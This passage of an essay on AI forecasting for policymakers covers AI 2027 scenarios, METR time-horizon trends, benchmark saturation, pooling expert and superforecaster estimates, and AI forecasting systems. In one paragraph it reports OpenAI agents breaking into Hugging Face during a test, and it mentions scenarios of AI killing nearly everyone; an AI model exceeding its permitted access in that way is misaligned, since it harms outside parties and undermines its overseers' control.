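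An alternative ending should work better because it gives the reader a second outcome to imagine. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who explain why one outcome might happen come to expect it more, and that also explaining a plausible alternative reduces this effect. But the alternative has to be plausible and differ on the point in question. AI 2027's two endings separate only after AI has begun to automate AI research, and both lead to superintelligence soon afterwards. They show that the outcome is uncertain, but a reader of both has imagined the same fast timeline twice. To convey doubt about the date, the story would have to branch in 2025 or 2026.

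AI 2040 branches earlier but has the opposite problem, because readers may mistake a hope for a forecast. Its authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if that happens. He had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan by the time he discussed it on a Lawfare podcast. One critic complained that readers can't tell which parts of the story the authors want and which they included only for realism. An official might cite the handover of power to AI in 2040 as expert advice, though it isn't clear that any of the experts would choose that date.

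Scenarios can affect their writers in these ways too. Working on AI 2027 persuaded Alexander that if takeoff is as fast as the scenario describes, safety will depend on a few people inside AI companies. He therefore leaned towards urging safety-minded people to join them, though he warned that nobody had checked the idea. But writers don't have to believe everything in their scenarios, and Alexander remained sceptical that robot factories would be built as quickly as AI 2027 describes, even though he put his name to it.

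Most officials won't write anything on that scale, but the AI Futures Project thinks even one page is better than nothing. Kokotajlo suggests starting from AI 2027, keeping everything up to the first point of disagreement and writing a new continuation from there. An official who thinks a shortage of chips will stop the speed-up in early 2027 could begin at that point and describe what OpenBrain does next. The official would still be deferring to the AI 2027 team about everything earlier, but would at least know which part of the scenario they had taken from the team and which part was their own judgement.

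## Does AI change too fast to be forecast?

An official who rewrites *AI 2027* from the first point where they disagree with it has still made a forecast. Some critics think governments shouldn't act on such forecasts. One objection is that nothing in the past resembles advanced AI closely enough to base a forecast on. Another is that AI changes so fast that any trend is out of date before anyone can use it.

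The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the first complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which is mainly about the risk that AI causes human extinction. They think a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it limits people's freedom, for example by restricting AI models that anyone can download. A forecaster could base those reasons on past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

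### No past cases, no theory and no way to keep score

A car insurer predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk, but only for current technology.

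A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. They can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones and use physics to estimate what size would be catastrophic. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that far shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control.

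Forecasters must then rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Track records can't settle who is right, because they hardly register errors about rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the truth. The other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Reporting 1% when the truth is p worsens the expected Brier score by (0.01 − p)², so over all questions the second forecaster's average is worse by only

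$$\int_0^{0.01}(0.01-p)^2\,dp=\frac{0.01^3}{3}\approx 0.0000003.$$

Luck affects scores much more than this difference does. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting the difference.

The trillion figure depends on their assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about 80,000 questions are enough, including about 800 on events with a true chance below 1%. That is still far too many to be practical, since the tournament had 172.

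Their suspicion that the published risks are too high is less convincing. They think people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters. But the median superforecaster in the tournament put the risk at 0.38%, which doesn't suggest that superforecasters are a group selected for worrying about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because these resolve often enough to show who is good at predicting them. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of human-machine "intelligence parity" by 2040, but thought it meant little for policy because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

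So their argument applies much more to the end of AI 2027, where AI kills nearly everyone, than to its revenue figures. It also doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, since extinction would be just as unprecedented if progress were slow.

### Sceptics make forecasts too

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course on AI policy, summarises the prediction as effects that unfold gradually over decades while existing institutions keep people in control.

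This forecast takes the outside view, using earlier general-purpose technologies as its reference class. That doesn't contradict their other essay, which objects to numerical probabilities of extinction. But it's open to the same challenge, because AI, unlike electricity, may be able to do research that improves the technology itself.

The evidence so far doesn't show whether they or their opponents are right. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of Denmark that found little effect of AI on the labour market up to early 2024. That is consistent with AI being a normal technology, but a much more disruptive technology could also have little effect in its early years. A prediction about "decades" will also take decades to check. An official who decides not to prepare because of this essay is deferring to its authors, just as someone who prepares because of AI 2027 is deferring to Kokotajlo and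 his colleagues.

### Steady totals and surprising details

Some aspects of AI are more predictable than others. Sarma and colleagues rate several signals by how consistent and independent they are. Trends in computing power and investment get the top rating, while specific dates for AGI and forecasts of economic effects get the lowest. Forecasters can still get a highly rated signal wrong. 80,000 Hours notes that the 2022 superforecasters' predictions about growth in training compute have already proved wrong.

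Broad measures of capability have also risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI estimates that its Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Extending Epoch's trend would have underestimated the yearly rise on OpenAI's measure by about 15%, which is a good result for an AI forecast.

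Progress at individual companies is less regular. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on Anthropic's version of the index. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that part of this speedup was Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

The total can also stay steady while its causes change. OpenAI has published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out, this barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason step by step. Then pretraining began to improve quickly again. A forecaster watching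 only pretraining would have missed the progress of 2024 and 2025, and one who had written pretraining off would have missed the progress of 2026. (OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on a small amount of text, so the exact shape of the curve may be wrong.)

Forecasters also can't tell from the total which abilities will come next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

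A forecast of one particular ability can fail within months. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast AI's 50% time horizon without written reasoning, meaning the length of task it can complete half the time without writing out any reasoning. Their median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though this is rough because Astra could do nearly all of their tasks.

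### How much the starting year matters

Extending a trend still requires judgment, because someone has to decide where the trend starts. In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for the 50% time horizon over three periods. The table below applies each doubling time to an AI system with a 12-hour horizon. The last column instead starts from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and was the most capable model in METR's January data.

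| Data used | Doubling time | 12 hours becomes, after one year | After two years | 40-hour horizon arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 43 hours | 160 hours | June 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours | 570 hours | December 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 209 hours | 3,600 hours | August 2026 |

After one year, the three forecasts range from about one working week to about five. After two years, they range from a month's work to almost two years' work. Yet all three are based on the same organisation's measurements, and none involves a mistake.

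If progress has sped up, the long window includes slow early years that no longer matter. But the short window contains few models, so one unusual release can change the result. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task suite that month, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, though the AI systems hadn't changed. At the new rate, a time horizon of 12 hours would grow to 209 hours in a year instead of 123.

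In November 2026, METR published a newer measurement, using an updated set of tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

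Astra came out in early September, about a month later than the shortest window implied, three months earlier than the middle one implied and nine months earlier than the longest. This counts fairly strongly against the longest window. It doesn't distinguish between the other two, because METR's range of 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 is wide enough to move the implied dates by about three months in either direction, even at the fastest pace. The tasks have also changed, so this is only a rough test.

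Past data also can't show where growth will stop. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. An S-shaped curve, which levels off, looks exponential at first, so tiny differences in the early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it would also see none shortly before one began.

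The disagreement looks smaller when expressed in dates. Going from 12 hours to 160, about a month of work, takes 11 months at the fastest rate and two years at the slowest. That range of about a year is good enough for an official to set a deadline for having an emergency plan ready. The same rates are almost useless for predicting how capable AI will be in two years, because the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 20.

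### When models outgrow the tests

A test saturates when AI does so well on it that further progress no longer shows in its scores. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and since then the leading models have scored so similarly that the test barely distinguishes them.

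Time horizons were meant to avoid this, because tasks can always be made longer, but someone has to build the longer tasks and time people doing them. METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The reason lies in how METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. With h for the 50% horizon and k for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve can be written as

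$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}.$$

To take invented numbers, suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and an AI system succeeds at 80% of them. The suite then contains no tasks that the system fails half the time, so h depends on extending the curve beyond the data:

$$h=16\times 4^{1/k}.$$

This gives 64 hours if k is 1 and 116 hours if k is 0.7. A few faulty tasks could cause this small change in the slope, which nearly doubles the horizon. Fast progress makes the problem worse because AI systems reach the end of the suite before anyone has built and timed longer tasks.

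Scores can also depend on the software that connects a model to the test, known as a harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the model a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored only 62.7% with the neutral harness that the test's organisers use to compare companies. A forecast of 80% would have been far too low by the first score and far too high by the second. A forecasting question therefore needs to name the harness as well as the test.

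In its November update, METR tried to get ahead of the problem by using longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that growth remained exponential for some abilities, but that AI did worse where success takes judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So AI can stay on trend on tasks that a computer can mark, while progress on choosing research directions, which matters just as much for automating research, remains hard to measure.

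The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is enormous. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own research, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he instead converts the models' scores on Epoch's index into task lengths, the results are 33 and 41 times as long.

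Part of that gap comes from differences in who is timed. METR times contractors who are new to the problem, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of three or four. If AI's horizon on real work grew as fast as on METR's tasks, even the full factor of 33 would take five doublings to close, or 15 months at the fastest of METR's rates.

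Naam's more important claim is that it doesn't grow as fast, and that the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short time, and according to the iXBT article, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to AI. If they hand over harder work as AI improves, the success rate will understate progress.

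Other figures from the same data suggest faster progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also varied by type of work, from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training. Officials should therefore check which type of work a horizon covers before planning around it.

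### Forecasts can change the outcome

A prediction about AI can influence what companies and governments do, and so affect the outcome, unlike an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry built its roadmaps around the law, and Gordon Moore himself called it more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. A forecast of AGI by 2030 could similarly attract money and talent that bring the date forward.

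A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a warning leads governments to take precautions and nothing bad happens, the forecaster gets a poor Brier score for a useful prediction. Forecasters can avoid this by making the forecast conditional, for example by estimating the chance of a catastrophe if nobody adds safeguards.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that it's unclear what an AI future without precautions would look like. With an asteroid, taking no precautions means that people do nothing and it arrives. But AI companies always work on making their systems do what users want, because otherwise nobody would buy them. Two forecasters who both say 10% may therefore be imagining different futures. It helps to name a specific measure, so an official could ask for the chance of a serious accident with and without a particular law.

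Events in 2026 show how quickly a decision can interrupt a trend. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. The company then abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Incidents and internal tests reportedly prompted these decisions, which no curve fitted to earlier models could have predicted. There is no evidence that a forecast caused any of them.

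So far, the interruptions have been too short to affect the trend much. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that a successor came out on 17 November. If the time horizon doubles every 110 days, a two-week pause in all progress would make it about 8% shorter than it would otherwise have been, a difference too small for METR's measurements to detect. A year's pause would make it about a tenth as long, so a long-range forecast has to include a guess about politics.

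Measurements can also become part of policy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a basis for shared safety standards and future efforts to pace AI development. If companies agreed on limits based on pretraining loss, the loss curve would partly reflect those limits. Companies would also have a reason to make progress in ways the measure doesn't capture.

### Is there an alternative to forecasting?

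An official who refuses to forecast still relies on predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor make one when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. On their blog, AI Snake Oil, a reader named Aryeh Englander replied that uncertainty means the risk could also be high, and asked whether policies shouldn't help in that case too.

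The unstated forecast can be made explicit with a little arithmetic. Suppose a plan costs C and would prevent a fraction e of a loss L. On average it pays for itself if the probability of the loss is above

$$p=\frac{C}{eL}.$$

If an emergency plan costs $10 million and would prevent a tenth of a $100 billion loss, it is worth its cost when the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. An official who rejects the plan because nobody knows the probability is acting as if it were below 0.1%, unless they doubt the other numbers or have some other objection.

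This is a good reply to anyone who treats inaction as neutral, but it doesn't show that people decide better once they have a number. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist if their estimate were about a thousandth of that. If people interpret probabilities so differently, quoting one may make a claim sound more authoritative without telling readers anything more.

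A very uncertain forecast can also be useful. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to boarding an aeroplane when 30% of experts say it will explode and 70% say it won't. The experts' disagreement wouldn't be a reason to board. The analogy is imperfect because a passenger can take another flight, whereas restricting AI is expensive and the costs fall unevenly. Aircraft engineers also have a tested theory of why aeroplanes explode.

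Whether the official has to decide whom to trust depends on the cost of the precaution. In METR's pilot, superforecasters gave an 8% chance to a threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029, and experts gave 20%. If such an acceleration would cause the $100 billion loss, both forecasts justify the $10 million plan many times over. If the plan cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 10%, and only the experts' forecast would justify it. At $5 billion, neither would. The official needs to defer to one group or find better evidence only when the cost falls between these extremes.

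Defenders of forecasting also point out that rapid change makes expert knowledge go out of date. For example, in its *Independent Assessment* of Anthropic, the source of the factor of 1.9, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised it, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

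However, Greenblatt's number was an explicit forecast, and it went out of date as quickly as any expert's opinion. Insiders at Anthropic came closest, estimating the company's speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before the report. Fast change therefore favours people with the latest data, who are often domain experts at AI companies with a stake in the answer. Explicit forecasts still have the advantage that everyone can see when they were wrong.

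Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion in the same way. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An official who tells a minister that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic is deferring to METR's interpretation of documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

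## How can forecasts and expert opinion be used together?

METR's staff read Anthropic's internal documents and could suggest why progress had sped up, which outside forecasters couldn't do. But someone who can explain a trend may still be bad at estimating how likely it is to continue. One option is for experts to explain the mechanisms and forecasters to estimate the probabilities. An engineer can tell an official that AI agents struggle with experiments that take weeks to give a result. A forecaster can then look up how long similar obstacles have lasted and state a probability that people can score later.

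The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute thinks forecasting research is at its best when it combines detailed written analysis with forecasts. He gives the example of AI and biological weapons, where one of the institute's advisers wrote a detailed analysis of the risk and a panel of experts gave probabilities. He admits that nobody has written such an analysis on most major topics.

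### Pooling two groups' numbers

If experts and forecasters give different probabilities, the official can pool them. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, domain experts gave an average of 24.6% to four AI results that came true, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Suppose these were the two groups' forecasts of a single event. A common method converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean and converts back:

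$$\sqrt{\frac{0.246}{0.754}\times\frac{0.097}{0.903}}\approx 0.187, \qquad \frac{0.187}{1.187}\approx 0.16.$$

| | Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 24.6% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Superforecasters | 9.7% | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Pooled | 16% | 0.71 | 0.02 |

Either way, the pooled forecast on a single question is more accurate than the worse group's forecast and less accurate than the better group's. Pooling therefore protects an official who might otherwise have relied on the worse group.

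Over many questions, pooling expert and forecaster predictions can be more accurate than relying on either group if they make different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen, and the experts gave them 90% and 30% while the forecasters gave them 30% and 90%. Each group's average Brier score is 0.25, but averaging their forecasts gives 60% both times and a better score of 0.16. Pooling had no such benefit on the tournament's AI questions, because both groups' forecasts were too low on all four.

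The plain average of 24.6% and 9.7% is 17%, so the choice of formula hardly matters here. It matters more for small probabilities. The tournament's median forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%, which have a plain average of 1.7% and a geometric pool of 1.1%. One very confident sceptic can also lower the geometric pool a lot. If one person says 10% and another says 0.001%, the plain average is about 5% and the geometric pool is about 0.1%.

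### Whose forecast should count for more?

The official could give more weight to the group with the better record. In the geometric method, this means raising each group's odds to the power of its weight. If w is the experts' weight, the pooled odds are

$$o_{\text{pool}}=o_{\text{experts}}^{\,w}\times o_{\text{forecasters}}^{\,1-w}.$$

Giving the experts three quarters of the weight moves the pooled forecast from 16% to 20%.

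It is hard to decide which track record to base the weights on. Experts and superforecasters tied over all 38 resolved questions in the tournament, which suggests equal weights. Judging by AI benchmarks alone would favour the experts, while judging by hydrogen prices would favour the superforecasters. Most forecasters earn their reputations on elections, wars and economic data, which may be weak evidence of their skill on AI. By early 2024, Metaculus forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.182 on AI questions, worse than the 0.11 overall, though the AI questions may have been harder. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) also warns that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

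The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to identify the best forecasters of AI from its own panel. They would at least be judged on AI questions, but a short record can reflect luck. If 200 panellists each have an even chance of beating the median on any question, about six of them will beat it on five independent questions in a row without any skill. Until the records are longer, an official has little reason to give some forecasters much more weight than others.

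### Finding what two people disagree about

Pooling also hides why people disagree. If one adviser says 40% and another says 10%, an official who plans for the pooled figure of 21% does not know what evidence would show which adviser is right.

In a structured dispute, two advisers look for a crux, a question whose answer would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute rates cruxes by their value of information and their value of discrimination. The value of information is how much one person expects to learn about the main question from the answer. The value of discrimination is how far two people expect their views to converge once they know the answer.

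Suppose the advisers are forecasting whether AI will automate AI research by 2032, and the possible crux is whether AI can do month-long research projects by the end of 2027. Their invented forecasts are:

| | Chance of the milestone | Main forecast now | If AI reaches the milestone | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 50% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Adviser B | 10% | 10% | 55% | 5% |

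The gap between them is now 30 percentage points. It will shrink to 5 if AI reaches the milestone and to 15 if it doesn't. They disagree mostly about whether AI will reach the milestone and hardly at all about what would follow, so the official should watch for it.

Real disputes are harder to resolve. The institute arranged a debate between superforecasters who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and people who were worried about it. After up to 80 hours of work, the sceptics' median probability had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. Resolving one of the best short-term cruxes they found would have narrowed the gap between the groups, which was roughly 20 percentage points, by only about one point. No result before 2030 could settle the part of their disagreement that was about the more distant future.

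Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to find out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. New measurements can settle a dispute about facts. But if two advisers agree on the risks of a law and disagree about how much freedom to give up, a forecast won't settle the matter.

### Turning scenarios into questions

In 2020 Peter Scoblic, an expert on forecasting and nuclear risk, and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Scenario planners describe futures that matter but don't say which is becoming more likely, while forecasters give precise answers, but often to questions too narrow to matter. Scoblic and Tetlock wanted planners to write contrasting scenarios first, then derive several short-term questions from each, so that forecasts on those questions would show early which future was becoming more likely.

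Suppose an official has two scenarios, fast progress and a plateau, and for simplicity assumes that one of them will happen. One of the questions is whether an AI company's revenue will double next year. The official thinks this has an 80% chance in the fast scenario and a 40% chance in the plateau. If forecasters who haven't read the scenarios say 70%, the official can work out the weight w that their answer implies for the fast one:

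$$0.8w+0.4(1-w)=0.7, \qquad w=0.75.$$

The official learns this before the year begins. If revenue then doubles, the odds of the fast scenario double too.

A question is useful only if its likely answer differs between the scenarios. If revenue had an 80% chance of doubling under both, neither the forecast nor the result would help tell them apart. A single question can also mislead, since revenue might double because of a price rise, which is why Scoblic and Tetlock wanted clusters of questions. The 80% and 40% are the weak point, because someone has to judge what each scenario implies. Domain experts are well suited to making that judgment, and the official will probably defer to them.

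### Contingencies and triggers

Sarma and colleagues give similar advice in their 2026 review for RAND. They advise governments to treat AI forecasts as contingencies to plan for and to attach observable triggers to each plan. Their suggested triggers include AI completing several-week software projects without human help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, governments would have to revise any plan that assumes slow progress.

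They also match the timing of a policy to the evidence it needs. Support for retraining workers can wait until job losses show up in the data. The timing of safety measures should depend on what AI systems can do, because waiting for harm could mean acting too late.

The second trigger is hard for outsiders to observe. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to track how much of their research is done by AI, but recognise that no company wants to be the first to reveal this. They suggest that companies agree on common measures, perhaps with a government's help.

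They also want independent experts to challenge the assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with events. For example, the median forecast of AI 2027's timelines model moved by more than two years after outsiders found mistakes in it. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own review doesn't fully meet that standard, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it, though humans reviewed the drafts.

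Their last advice on using forecasts is to ask conditional questions, such as how likely an accident is with and without a particular law.

The answers can still be misleading. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, points out that a conditional forecast isn't a causal one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an alarming incident next year, which would make both a safety law and a later accident more likely:

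| | Chance the law passes | Chance of an accident without the law | Chance of an accident with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming incident | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| No incident | 10% | 5% | 4% |

In this invented example, the law cuts the risk by a fifth whether or not there is an incident. But the overall chance of an accident is about 17% if the law passes and 6% if it doesn't, because the law passes mostly when things are already going badly. An official who compared only those two figures would wrongly conclude that the law causes accidents. Asking separately about futures with and without an incident solves the problem here, but a real law may have ten such complications, which makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, more than any human panel would answer questions about.

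### Has forecasting improved any decisions?

In 2026 a forecaster who had once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold argued that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, should stop funding forecasting. He put their spending on it at nearly $100 million and saw no demonstrably better decisions in return, while supporters of other causes could point to families lifted out of poverty or hens moved out of cages. He thought forecasting survived because it was fun and had become part of effective altruist culture.

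The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied that much of the influence is private. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, and had advised senior US national security officials, but that he couldn't share details. His main public example was a call for better AI benchmarks by Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The tournament's participants had predicted that AI would soon outgrow most existing tests, and the institute heard that this prediction helped inspire the call.

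He also accepted part of the criticism. Forecasting had fallen far short of his hopes, and the institute had struggled to find people who predict AI well. He thought it should be compared with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to measure.

Neither side has proved its case. Confidential advice can be valuable, but anyone who believes that this advice was valuable is deferring to the institute, which has an interest in the answer, or to funders who have seen the details. Forecasts may also influence decisions without improving them. One commenter thought that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made AI companies' policies worse. Someone involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, knew of no randomised trials testing whether forecasts improve decisions, but was working on one.

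Another complaint is that forecasters publish a probability and discard the reasoning. In 2024 a founder of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts with explanations, argued that the facts and models behind a forecast are often more valuable than the number. Tournaments discourage forecasters from writing these down, because winning requires covering dozens of questions. Even in the institute's long dispute about AI risk, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half per question.

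Sometimes a numerical forecast is enough, as with the chance of rain. But an official who pools forecasts also needs some of the reasoning behind them, because the numbers alone don't show whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI may make forecasts cheap enough to ease some of these problems. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model with added software that makes it search for evidence, divide the question into parts and combine several answers. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. A rival system from Preseen estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. All three estimates could be wrong, but hiring a team of superforecasters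 would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

Two main tests measure whether AI forecasters are as good as the best people. The first is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

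The superforecasters in this comparison last answered questions in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on later ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself says that its comparison grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

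Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are forecasting at all. On market questions they can see the current market price, and one older model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the price they were shown, after allowing for the number of tests. With 527 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 would succeed by luck. The superforecasters' median didn't beat the price either, so this weakness isn't specific to AI. An official who can already see a good market price may therefore gain little from adding AI or superforecaster forecasts.

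Metaculus runs the second test and uses fresh human forecasts. Each season, a team of its best forecasters, called Pros, answers some of the same questions as a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores against the Pros, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
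| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, one point corresponds to roughly a 1% difference in the probability a team gave to the actual outcome. The summer gap is therefore tiny, but the test's p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, which is too wide to show that the teams are equal. Four of the ten Pros also beat every individual bot.

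The bots did better in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open competition in which Hindustan Times reports that they came first, second and fifth. But luck has a large effect on the results of a single cup, and only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten partway through the summer.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. That projection was for ordinary models with a standard prompt, while the bot team in the summer tie could use specialised software, so the tie doesn't show that the projected date was too late. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that good software is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

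Adding weak forecasters to a pool can make its forecasts worse. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the ten best. Track records therefore matter when the questions are similar.

It is unclear how much better AI forecasters can become. Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens depends on chance. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate the limit from loose analogies, such as how far chess programs have surpassed grandmasters. If a market gives 50% to an event that then happens, the best possible AI might have given it 54–62%. That would be a real improvement, but an official would still be very unsure.

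### Is trusting an AI forecaster a form of deference?

An official who accepts the 7% without reading any of the 212 sources is deferring to FutureSearch's system. There are fairly good grounds for deferring on questions like those in the tests, where AI forecasters have long public records, but much weaker grounds on the questions this official cares about.

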